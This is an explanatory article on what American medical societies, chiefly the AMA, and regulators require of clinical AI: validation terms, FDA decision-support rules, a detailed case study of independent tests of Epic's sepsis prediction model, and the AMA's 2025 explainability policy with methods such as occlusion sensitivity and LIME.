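# What Medical Societies Require Before Clinical AI Is Used: Independent Validation, Ethical Review and Monitoring

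## What medical societies can demand and the terms they use

Clinical AI is software built with machine learning that informs or makes decisions about a patient's diagnosis, treatment or care. It might mark suspicious areas on a scan, warn ward staff that a patient is getting worse, or suggest a drug. Medical societies, the professional associations of doctors, ask for such software to be tested by someone other than its developer, checked for ethical problems, and monitored after a hospital starts using it. In some cases they also ask that the software give reasons for its output that a doctor can follow.

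Suppose a company offers an emergency doctor a program that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and reports that it finds 90% of them. The company measured this on its own collection of X-rays, perhaps from large teaching hospitals with newer machines and sicker patients. The doctor cannot tell from that figure how well the program will work on the department's own patients, which is the problem the societies' demands address. A council of the American Medical Association (AMA) wrote in *Framework to Convey Evidence-Based Medicine in AI Tools Used in Clinical Decision* (2026) that many tools still lack validation across varied real-world settings, and that evidence of improved patient outcomes is mixed.

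### What force a society's words have

The AMA is the broadest of the American societies and convenes more than 190 state and specialty societies. The American College of Radiology (ACR) represents a single specialty. Neither can license a product or take one off the market, and a company can ignore their statements without breaking the law. They rely on the powers of other bodies.

One way medical societies can press their demands is by lobbying. Much AMA policy instructs the AMA itself on what to argue for in Congress, in the states and before federal agencies. This lobbying does not always succeed. In 2022 federal health officials proposed to hold doctors liable for discrimination by clinical algorithms. The AMA supported a ban on such discrimination but strongly opposed the new liability. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* records that the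 officials finalised the rule anyway and that doctors must now make "reasonable efforts" to find and reduce such harm.

Medical societies can also press for conditions on payment. In its 2019 policy on AI (H-480.939), the AMA argues that insurers and public programmes should pay for clinical AI only if it has clinical validation and high-quality clinical evidence behind it, and should pay nothing for a system whose contract forbids users to talk about its faults. The AMA does not decide what insurers cover, but it maintains the codes American doctors use for billing. The ACR has a different source of influence, since it accredits imaging facilities and can set conditions for the departments that use AI.

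Liability may matter most to an individual doctor. A court in a malpractice case decides whether the doctor met the standard of care, which is roughly what a competent colleague in the same field would have done. A society's guidance can serve as evidence of that standard. The AMA expects AI to enter these standards specialty by specialty. It warns that doctors could face a claim if they pick a tool with no evidence of clinical validation or use one on patients its maker never intended it for, and that they might one day face one for failing to use AI. These are forecasts by an association whose members would be the defendants, and the AMA concedes that no clear legal standard exists yet. It proposes that developers of autonomous systems accept liability for failures and carry insurance, and that doctors with no reason to suspect a problem be protected from liability.

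### How the AMA makes policy

An AMA policy starts as a resolution from members or as a report from the Board of Trustees or a council. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), for example, is a resolution by Roxanne Tyroch, a physician in the AMA's private practice section. She gives her reasons in "whereas" clauses, then asks the AMA in two "resolved" clauses to draft model laws against using AI as a substitute for a physician and against licensing AI "providers". A resolution of this kind binds nobody until the delegates vote for it.

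Before the vote, a reference committee, a small panel of delegates, hears comments and recommends what to do with the text. The House of Delegates, in which physicians, residents and medical students represent every state and medical field, then decides. When the House approves a report, it normally adopts the recommendations and files the rest. The AMA's log of its 2025 annual meeting lists one such result as "Adopted as Amended, Remainder of Report Filed" (AMA, 2026). The arguments in a report, including the AMA's views on malpractice law, are therefore background rather than policy. Policy numbers that begin with H mark standing positions, and those that begin with D mark directives, which order the AMA to do something.

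A proposal's wording can soften before it is adopted. In 2025 the AMA's House of Delegates asked for a report on how AI tools should show doctors the quality of the medical evidence behind their advice. After a literature search, the Council on Science and Public Health proposed that the AMA promote transparency so that the grading of evidence and its sources are clearly communicated to physicians. The report went to Reference Committee E and then to the House in June 2026. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that, under the adopted version, doctors should have enough information to make sound decisions, which "may include" the grading of evidence, depending on the tool.

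This procedure has produced three general policies on AI. The House passed the first, H-480.940, in 2018. In it, the AMA committed to promoting AI that is clinically validated, transparent and reproducible, and that does not worsen disparities in care. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* reported that the AMA prefers "augmented intelligence" to stress that the software assists doctors. H-480.939, on payment and liability, followed in 2019.

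The House adopted the third, H-480.931, on 12 November 2024, after delegates had debated a report and two resolutions on AI that June without reaching consensus. Some speakers feared that telling patients about AI would burden hospitals, amount to a new form of informed consent and damage patients' trust in their doctors. In response, the Board limited disclosure to AI that directly affects medical decisions at the point of care and did not require a consent procedure.

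Under H-480.931, a developer should tell buyers which patients and settings the product is for, what data it was trained on, and how it has performed in practices like theirs. The developer should also show evidence that clinical experts have validated the product in the intended population, and describe how it will monitor for declining performance. If a developer withholds this information, doctors "should carefully consider whether or not to engage" with the product. The policy includes no sanction beyond the buyer's refusal. The delegates evidently saw this weakness, because in the same policy they called voluntary compliance insufficient and asked for national rules.

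### The terms

Validating a model means comparing its output with the truth, for instance with diagnoses that doctors have confirmed. Validations differ most importantly in whose patients supply the data and who runs the test.

- External validation uses patients from places or periods that played no part in building the model. A Boston company tries its X-ray program on images from Phoenix.
- Independent validation is the work of people who neither built nor sell the system. A university group tests the same program and publishes whatever it finds.
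- Local validation takes place on the patients and equipment of the hospital that will use the system. The Phoenix hospital runs the program on its own X-rays from last winter before it signs a contract.

A company that tests its own product in a distant hospital has done external validation, but not independent validation. AMA policies use such terms more loosely. H-480.939 makes "clinical validation" a condition of payment without defining the term, and H-480.931 presents "external validation" as a way to monitor a model over time.

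Two measures recur in the results. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a condition whom the system flags: if 20 patients have a collapsed lung and the program flags 18, its sensitivity is 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the condition: if the program flags 100 patients and 60 have a collapsed lung, the value is 60%. The second figure depends heavily on how common the condition is. With specificity standing for the share of healthy patients whom the system correctly leaves alone, and prevalence for the share of all patients who have the condition:

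Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

A hypothetical program detects collapsed lungs on X-rays with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The developer tests it on a collection in which half the X-rays show a collapsed lung, but in the emergency department only one in fifty does.

| Per 1,000 X-rays | Developer's collection | Emergency department |
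|---|---|---|
| Patients with a collapsed lung | 500 | 20 |
| Correct flags | 450 | 18 |
| False flags | 50 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 16% |

The program is equally good in both columns, but in the emergency department five out of six flags are false alarms. Sensitivity can also change if the patients are less ill or the machines are older, and no formula will reveal that change.

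A system's performance may also drift after purchase, meaning that it changes over time as patients, equipment or practice change. For example, a hospital buys new X-ray machines, and the program starts to miss small collapses. Monitoring means measuring performance repeatedly to catch such changes, for instance by comparing the program's flags with the radiologists' final reports each month. An audit is a documented examination against stated criteria, done at set times or after set events. In June 2026 the House of Delegates asked for audits of the tools insurers use to review claims. According to Henry, the delegates want an audit at least every year, and another whenever the model, its training data or the relevant clinical guidelines change materially.

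Transparency is disclosure of how a system was built, on what data, for what use and with what results. For example, a data sheet showing that the X-ray program was trained only on adults gives a children's hospital reason to hesitate before using it. Explainability is the system's ability to give reasons for a particular output, in a form that a qualified person can interpret and act on. The X-ray program does this when it outlines the strip of lung edge that led it to flag a patient. A product can have one without the other. The AMA council's 2026 report treats both as parts of transparency, which is one reason people conflate them in debates.

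Ethical review means that a research ethics committee or another named body examines a system's effects on consent, fairness, privacy and patients' interests. A committee might ask whether the hospital may send its patients' X-rays to the company to train the system further.

### What regulators already check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device. It describes its premarket check as a focused review of overall safety and effectiveness, including whether the studies were diverse enough for the intended use. Of 1,430 AI devices that the FDA had authorised through 2025, 1,376 went through the 510(k) process, according to a study covered in AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*. In this process, the lightest of the main routes, a manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent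 to one already legally on the market, but clearance does not establish how the product will perform on a particular hospital's patients.

Other software escapes review altogether. Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice and leaves the decision to the clinician. Under a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, such software is not a device if it meets four conditions, which the agency interprets in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January 2026:

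1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests and sensors.
2. It works from medical information such as a laboratory result or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgement with recommendations and does not replace or direct that judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so as not to rely primarily on it.

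The X-ray program is a device because it fails the first condition. An alarm for sepsis or stroke that draws only on the medical record is also a device, because it gives a specific diagnostic output and leaves little time for review. A program that lists suitable cholesterol drugs for a patient can fall outside the definition of a device.

The FDA relaxed its guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026, after critics said the 2022 version restricted software more than the statute required. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency will no longer enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program may now recommend one antibiotic based on symptoms,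 recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. The FDA still considers time pressure, so it will not oversee a program that predicts future heart attacks and strokes from factors such as blood pressure and smoking, but will oversee one that predicts them for the next 24 hours.

One of the FDA's examples resembles the emergency doctor's problem. A program suggests follow-up after a mammogram, and its developer reports training it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA would still class it as a device because the developer has not disclosed which inputs the program uses, how the cases divide by site, breast density or ethnicity, or which variables drove a recommendation. Without this information, a doctor cannot judge whether the results apply to other patients. A developer who discloses all this and meets the other conditions needs no FDA review. The agency then does not check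 the disclosed figures before sale, leaving buyers to do so. The guidance is also non-binding, so a developer may satisfy the statute in another way.

Generative AI, which composes new text or images, fits these categories badly because the same question can produce different answers. *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (Digital Health Insights, 2026) summarises a discussion paper on generative devices that the FDA published in August 2026. The agency suggested an examination, possibly with independent adjudicators, then a trial in real or realistic conditions and, where appropriate, monitoring for drift. These ideas impose no duties, and the FDA took comments on them until 19 October.

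The European Union has no exclusion like the American one. Its Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers software intended for diagnosis or treatment. For most of this software, a notified body (a certifier designated by a national government) must assess the evidence before sale. The AI Act of 2024 classes such products as high-risk and adds duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. Those duties were due to start for medical devices in August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them.

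### Scrutiny in proportion to harm

The AMA's general rule applies whether or not a regulator has reviewed the product. Under H-480.931, the more "disparate harm" (harm that falls more heavily on some groups of patients than on others) or other ill effects a system could cause, the more closely people should examine, test and supervise it. The 2019 policy had already tied oversight to risk and benefit, with the level of automation among the factors to weigh. Under the 2024 text, greater possible harm also strengthens the case for disclosure and means a physician should step in earlier.

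By this rule, a program that drafts appointment letters needs little testing, while an alarm used to decide who gets antibiotics needs a great deal. The rule does not specify a minimum positive predictive value, a number of patients or who must run the test. The delegates left standards for each field to specialty societies, clinical experts and specialists in medical computing.

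## The Epic sepsis model: what outside testing found

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the patient's organs begin to fail. About 1.7 million adults in the United States develop it each year and about 270,000 die, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the early signs, such as fever and a fast heartbeat, also occur in many other illnesses, and doctors can often be sure of sepsis only in hindsight. Hospitals therefore want an alarm that detects sepsis early, especially because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis figures.

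More than half of American hospitals use electronic health records from Epic Systems, which supplies a sepsis alarm with its software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls the alarm perhaps the most widely implemented machine learning model in health care. The AMA's Council on Science and Public Health used it in 2025 to illustrate the danger of relying on unexamined clinical AI.

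### How the model reached hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model calculates a score from 0 to 100 for each patient every 15 minutes, using vital signs, laboratory results and other entries in the medical record. Each hospital picks a threshold, and the model triggers an alert when a patient's score reaches it. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alarms.

The first version was a penalised logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a risk. Epic developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*.

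By 2021 Epic had 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals. The model came inside software they already ran, which made it easy to adopt. A STAT News investigation, summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, found that Epic also gave financial incentives to health systems that used its algorithms. The FDA's current guidance treats this type of sepsis alarm as a medical device, but Pew notes that Epic's model did not have to pass an FDA review before hospitals used it.

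Epic's customers could read its performance figures in a confidential information sheet. Karandeep Singh, a physician at the University of Michigan who chaired his health system's committee on machine learning, criticized such documents in Contagion's *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Tool Raises Questions About Proprietary Tools* (2021) because the developer alone decides what to test and what to report. Singh and his colleagues wrote that nobody had yet published an independent validation. Epic objected that they had overlooked two published studies. At least some of the earlier results came from Epic together with researchers at other health systems, so they were not independent of the developer.

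### The Michigan test of 2021

Andrew Wong, Singh and their colleagues published their own test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in June 2021. They looked back at 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The hospital held a licence for the model, so the validation was both local and independent.

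The team identified sepsis using criteria from Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which look for signs of infection and failing organs. According to NHLBI's *Widely used sepsis prediction tool is less effective than Michigan doctors thought*, 2,552 stays, just under 7%, involved sepsis by that definition. The team gave the model no credit for warnings that came after a clinician had intervened.

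The Michigan team's main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would achieve an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model would achieve 1. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team measured 0.63.

They then examined the alerts at a threshold of 6, which Michigan Medicine had adopted and which was within Epic's suggested range. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports a sensitivity of 33%, a specificity of 83% and a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 cases, or 67%, and generated alerts on 18% of all hospital stays.

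### What the figures mean on a ward

In 1,000 hospital stays at these rates, 70 patients have sepsis. The model catches 23 of them and misses 47. It generates alerts for 180 patients, 157 of whom don't have sepsis, so about one in eight alerts is correct.

That ratio depends on how common sepsis is. Suppose the model catches the same third of cases, and wrongly flags the same 17% of patients without sepsis, in hospitals where the condition is rarer:

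| Per 1,000 hospital stays | Sepsis in 7% | Sepsis in 3% | Sepsis in 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 30 | 10 |
| Correct alerts | 23 | 10 | 3 |
| False alerts | 157 | 164 | 167 |
| Missed cases | 47 | 20 | 7 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 6% | 2% |

The number of alerts hardly changes, because nearly all of them come from patients without sepsis, so staff do almost as much checking but find far fewer cases. (The first column shows 13% rather than the study's 12% because its inputs are rounded.) The two lower rates are realistic. In 2024 Dutta and colleagues counted sepsis in 2.9% of hospital encounters at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system, by one standard definition and 1.2% by another, although they included emergency visits that ended with the patient going home.

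A correct alert is useful only if doctors have not already acted. The Michigan team counted a case as treated in time if the patient received antibiotics before sepsis began or within three hours afterwards. Of the 843 sepsis patients the model caught, only 183 had not been treated in time. The model flagged nearly 7,000 patients in total, so about one in 38 of them had sepsis that was not treated in time.

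Some news reports misinterpreted the AUC. MedCity News' *Popular sepsis prediction model works ‘substantially worse’ than claimed, researchers find* (2021), for example, reported that the model classified patients correctly 63% of the time. At the Michigan threshold, the model classified about 80% of patients correctly. That higher figure means little, because about 93% of patients did not have sepsis, and a program that never generated an alert would have been right about all of them.

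### Why Epic's own figures were higher

Epic and the Michigan team measured different things. Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it, and billing practices differ between hospitals and departments. Wong told MedCity News that the model had in effect learned which patients would be billed for sepsis. Epic also dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Singh said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that its definition was imprecise and not the one that matters to patients.

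The timing matters because a model can look accurate when its score reflects what doctors already suspect. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics, and these orders enter the record. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first version of the model used antibiotics as an input. A doctor learns nothing new from a score that rises after the prescription, even though the score is accurate.

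A second Michigan group tested whether the Epic model could detect sepsis before clinicians did, in work announced in University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024). The model's first version had an AUC of 0.62 on scores from before patients met the criteria for sepsis, though some of those scores came after clinicians had recognised the condition. When the researchers kept only the scores from before treatment began, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance.

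Results also varied from place to place. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) reported a sensitivity of 14.7%, a positive predictive value of 7.6% and a median warning time of zero minutes in two county emergency departments in Texas. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* (Malcom) describes a comparison of hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses. A separate study that defined sepsis by diagnosis codes, much as Epic had, reported an AUC of 0.83. Researchers could therefore reproduce Epic's figures, but only with a definition of sepsis close to Epic's own.

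### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 study, saying the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It also said the study's threshold was low and suited a rapid response team that wants to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold, it said, would spare ward doctors and nurses many false alarms.

A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it would also have missed more cases, and the model was already missing two-thirds. The threshold also doesn't explain the low AUC, because AUC is calculated across all possible thresholds. The argument about tuning is stronger in principle, since a hospital should adjust a product to its own patients. But the weights in the first version were fixed, so a hospital could adjust little except the threshold and how staff responded to an alert.

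Epic's best argument was that doctors recognise many cases unaided and the model exists to find the harder ones. The company said that, by the study's own count, the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. An earlier warning could have mattered a great deal for those patients, but the study could not show whether it would have, because a high score in the record does not prove that a nurse or doctor would have acted on it.

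An experiment at MetroHealth, a public health system in Cleveland, gives some support to Epic. Researchers randomly assigned emergency patients to care with or without alerts from the first version of the sepsis model. The alerts went to pharmacists as well as to doctors and nurses. MetroHealth reports that when staff could see the alerts, patients received antibiotics sooner and on average spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial covered only one emergency department, but it suggests that a mediocre alarm can still help if the right people see it and have a routine for responding.

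Evidence on deaths is weaker. Dutta and colleagues discuss a before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began. They warn that staff who look harder for sepsis also find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if nobody's treatment improves.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022 that addressed much of the criticism. It replaced the single formula with gradient-boosted trees, a long series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. To define sepsis, Epic replaced billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international consensus definition that requires a suspected infection and a marked worsening in organ function. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first version, according to a news report archived by the AI Incident Database. Each hospital can also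 now train the model on its own past patients.

The largest independent test of this version appeared in February 2026. Andrew Wong was again the first author, this time with colleagues from several institutions. They followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems, using scores that the model had produced in real time. Epic's own tests had given an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers set the threshold at each one so that the model caught 60% of cases:

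| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUC | Threshold score | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the testing supported Epic's figures. The first version, which ran silently on the same patients, had an AUC between 0.65 and 0.84 and a positive predictive value between 7% and 14%. The new version performed better at every site, and its AUC fell slightly when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

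The differences between sites are still large. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than in Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common. The thresholds differed even more. Using Emory's threshold of 37 at Michigan would catch far fewer than 60% of cases, so a hospital has to test the model on its own patients just to choose a threshold.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded people who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases there.

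In the 2026 study, hospital staff could see the alerts, which may have prompted them to order the blood cultures and antibiotics that the researchers used to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated the results, although the rate of sepsis did not rise after the new version was introduced. Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem at Mass General Brigham by hiding the scores from clinicians while the model ran on 198,494 encounters in 2024. They had first trained it on about 250,000 earlier encounters from the same health system.

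The model's AUC was 0.89 with Sepsis-3, the definition used to train it. It was 0.94 with the definition Medicare uses to judge hospitals and 0.85 with the CDC's definition. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of Sepsis-3 cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead, and 11% of its alerts were correct. With the other two definitions, only 6% to 7% were correct. No threshold raised the share of correct alerts above 50%.

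An AUC of 0.89 also somewhat overstates the model's performance. About two-thirds of the encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and most of those patients are easy to tell from someone with sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers used only scores from before the first lactate test, which doctors often order when they suspect sepsis. Excluding scores from after the first blood culture or antibiotic order made little difference.

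A third test supports the same conclusion. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (June 2026) covers 31,951 hospital stays. The new version caught 62% of cases, with about six false alerts for every correct one.

The second version is clearly better at ranking patients, but most of its alerts are still false, and neither large study was designed to test whether it saves lives. Epic told Wong and colleagues that in August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, while more than 100 organisations still ran the original.

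### The AMA council's account of the case

In 2021 the Michigan team wrote that hundreds of hospitals were using such algorithms under loose federal rules, so professional organisations that draw up national guidelines should "make formal recommendations about their use". Pew likewise suggested that medical societies write guidance on validating and monitoring the tools in their own specialties.

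Four years later, the American Medical Association's science council summarized the case in a report on explainability, included in the deleg
ates' papers in *Reference Committee E* (2025). The report correctly states the two main results, that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases and generated alerts on 18% of patients, but other parts of its summary need correction.

- The council dates the release to the mid-2010s. That is when Epic collected the data. Pew dates the model's first use to 2017, and Wong and colleagues date its release to 2018.
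- The council writes that the model detected "seven percent of true sepsis cases that clinicians missed". The 7% is the 183 patients as a share of all 2,552 cases. Among the cases the model missed, 60% were still treated in time, which leaves about 684 that were not. Doctors were therefore late in roughly 867 cases, and the model flagged 183 of them, or 21%. The mistake is understandable, since the original paper's wording invites it.
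- The council compares the alerts with a "true positive sepsis rate of seven percent". That 7% is the share of patients who had sepsis. The true positive rate is another name for sensitivity, which was 33%.
- The council says the alerts resulted in significant "alert fatigue", the tendency of staff to stop responding to frequent alarms. The study counted alerts but did not measure how staff responded. There is anecdotal support: Anand Habib, a physician who wrote a commentary on the study, told of a patient with lung disease who set off the sepsis warning two or three times a day.

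Epic said that hospital administrators could see the model's full formula and every input, although the council also calls it a "black box", meaning that users cannot see how it reaches its output. The model is a logistic regression, which is among the easiest types to read. The public could not inspect it, however, and outsiders lacked evidence of how well it worked.

The case gives only limited support to a demand for explanations. If each alert had come with reasons, such as a fast heartbeat, a fever or a high white cell count, a doctor would have found them sensible, but they would have been equally sensible for many of the patients who did not have sepsis. No single explanation could have revealed that the model missed two cases in three, because a missed case produces no alert to explain. An explanation that listed an antibiotic order might have led a doctor to suspect that the model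 relied on the staff's own decisions, but establishing how often it did so took a comparison of thousands of scores with what happened to the patients. The second version of the model performs better than the first, even though it is harder to interpret because nobody can follow a long series of decision trees as they could a list of weights.

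## The American Medical Association's 2025 policy on explainable AI

The AMA council that cited the Epic sepsis model did so in a report on explainability. In June 2025 the House of Delegates adopted that report's recommendations with two changes of wording, and the AMA files the result as D-480.954. *Make sure health AI works for patients and physicians* (Robeznieks, 2025) prints the four clauses, which cover AI tools "for clinical applications":

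- Explainable AI that comes with safety and efficacy data should be the expected form. Exceptions should be "rare and justified", and they too need safety and efficacy data before anyone adopts or approves them.
- A device counts as explainable only if a "qualified human" can interpret its account of how it reached an output and act on it. Only independent third parties, such as regulators or specialty societies, should judge a claim of explainability. The developer's own declaration is not enough.
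- Explainability should not replace other ways of establishing safety and efficacy, such as randomised trials.
- A company's worries about its intellectual property do not cancel a patient's right to transparency and autonomy, and they should not outweigh the need for explainability.

The delegates also told the AMA to work with experts on a list of definitions for medical AI. The AMA council estimated that its recommendations would cost less than $1,000, which is not enough to examine a single product. Any third party examining products would have to find its own funding and write its own criteria.

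### What the clauses demand

The AMA's 2024 policy matches scrutiny to possible harm. The 2025 clause that makes explainable AI the expected form does not, so it sets the same expectation for a program that measures a bone as for one that recommends surgery. All developers must show that their products are safe and effective, so the only extra burden on a developer who cannot explain a product is to justify the exception. The policy does not specify to whom or on what grounds. The expectation that exceptions be rare describes the market as a whole, so it does not help decide a particular case.

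Under the adopted clause, the third party determines whether an algorithm is explainable, according to the AMA's press release. Some press reports described a broader role. Becker's Hospital Review's *AMA adopts new AI policy* reported that a third party would "verify the AI's algorithm", and *AMA Unveils New Policy to Boost Transparency in Clinical AI Tools* (Gamble, 2025) referred to "independent evaluations".

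An X-ray program might outline a strip of lung edge when it flags a collapsed lung. A panel of radiologists could look at 50 of these outlines, agree that they make sense, and certify the program as explainable without learning how many collapsed lungs it misses. The policy requires safety and efficacy data but lets the developer produce them, so it does not require independent validation.

### Two changes of wording

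In its draft, the council said only that exceptions should be rare. The committee added "and justified", according to the AMA's *Final Report of Reference Committee E* (2025). Without those words, an unexplained product could have passed simply because few others were like it.

The draft also required that a "trained expert" be able to interpret and act on the explanation, and the committee changed this to a "qualified human". The council had defined explainable AI as algorithms whose decisions an expert in the field could understand. By that standard, a heat map that only a radiologist can read would be enough, even if the program sends it to an emergency doctor. "Qualified human" suggests whoever is competent to make the decision at hand, who might be that doctor or a nurse. The change could raise the standard, because the explanation must make sense to a non-specialist, or lower it, if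 someone with less training is allowed to declare the explanation adequate. The policy defines neither "qualified" nor "actionable", but the word "human" rules out a second AI program as the interpreter.

The committee gave its reasons only in general terms. Speakers wanted to align the language with the AMA's other work and to avoid "boxing in" its later policy. The council objected that part of one amendment would substantially change the meaning, and the committee agreed.

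### The council's case for explanations

The AMA council's main argument is that explanations protect doctors' autonomy. Doctors who can see the reasons for a program's advice can compare them with what they know about the patient, then accept or discard the advice. Without those reasons, the council argues, doctors may feel compelled to act on an output they have no way of judging, and their years of training then play no part in the decision.

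Some of the council's own evidence conflicts with this. In a 2003 experiment, researchers told participants that an automated tool was performing better than they were, and 81% still ignored it. The council cites the figure to show that people distrust automation and that explanations might persuade them to trust it. Explanations would then have to make doctors more likely both to reject bad advice and to accept good advice, and only experiments with doctors can show whether explanations do both.

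The council illustrates its argument with a hypothetical program that advises on antibiotics. The version without explanations prints "treat" or "do not treat", and a doctor who follows a "do not treat" result will struggle to tell the patient why. The version with explanations compares the patient with 5,000 others of similar age, sex, weight, social history and temperature. It estimates an 80% chance of a mild viral infection and a 5% chance of a severe bacterial one, and advises against antibiotics because of side effects and resistance. A doctor reading this could recognise that a culture, a laboratory test for bacteria, would be a better guide, and could then give the program's advice less weight.

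Most of the benefit here comes from details simpler than an explanation. These are the size of the comparison group and the list of inputs, which a data sheet could supply, and the percentages, which express the program's confidence. The message doesn't explain how the program got from a temperature and a headache to 5%. The percentages also leave 15% unaccounted for, which a doctor deciding on antibiotics would want to ask about. Robeznieks reports that delegates at the same meeting separately called on developers to disclose an algorithm's confidence in its output.

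The council also describes a real program that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed very good at spotting wolves until the researchers found that it was detecting the snow in the wolf pictures. It labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The council argues that any expert who saw what the program's answers were based on would have rejected its results.

A test on new photographs would also have exposed the fault, provided they included huskies in snow or wolves on grass. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit for review, describes the medical equivalent, in which a model may learn a feature peculiar to the patients it trained on. For example, it might use a demographic trait as a sign of disease because people with that trait happened to be ill more often in the training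 data. The FDA notes that such errors are hard to spot when people cannot understand the variables a model uses, and concludes that an evaluation depends on the quality, diversity and quantity of the test data.

The FDA and the AMA council propose different remedies for the same failure. The varied tests proposed by the FDA show how often a program fails, while the explanations proposed by the AMA council can show why, sometimes from a single picture, so that the developer knows what to fix.

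### How software produces an explanation

A modern model combines so many numbers that even its developers may not know why it gave a particular output. The methods in the council's report therefore probe the model afterwards without changing it. Researchers call the results post hoc explanations.

#### Occlusion sensitivity

Occlusion sensitivity works on images. It measures how much a program's score changes when part of the image is hidden:

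1. The software runs the program on the whole image and records the score.
2. It covers one small area and runs the program again.
3. It subtracts the new score from the original. A large fall means that the program relied on the covered area.
4. It repeats this for every area and colours the image according to the results, which produces a heat map.

The council suggests removing one pixel at a time and says that this takes hundreds of runs. An image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels would need a million runs, so in practice the software covers larger patches, and a grid of 20 by 20 patches needs 400 runs.

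Suppose a program gives an X-ray a score of 0.90 for a collapsed lung, and the software covers three areas in turn:

| Area covered | New score | Fall in score |
|---|---|---|
| Tube in the chest | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Edge of the collapsed lung | 0.82 | 0.08 |
| Heart | 0.89 | 0.01 |

Doctors treat a collapsed lung by putting a tube in the chest. This program has mostly learned to recognise the tube, and therefore patients who already have a diagnosis, just as the other program learned to recognise snow. A radiologist would see the fault at once from the heat map.

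The same method can also hide the fault. If the X-ray shows two tubes and either one is enough to produce the program's score, covering just one leaves the score at 0.90, and the heat map marks neither. Covering a patch also makes the image unlike any in the program's training data, so the patch itself may cause a drop in the score. A heat map shows which areas affected the score, but not what the program detected there. If the lung edge lights up, a radiologist will naturally assume that the program detected a collapse, although it may have responded to a fold of skin in the same place.

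#### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) can handle text and medical records as well as images. LIME makes many slightly altered versions of one patient's data, runs the AI program on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. The weights in that formula serve as the explanation, and might show a doctor how much a patient's age and body weight contributed to the reading of a scan.

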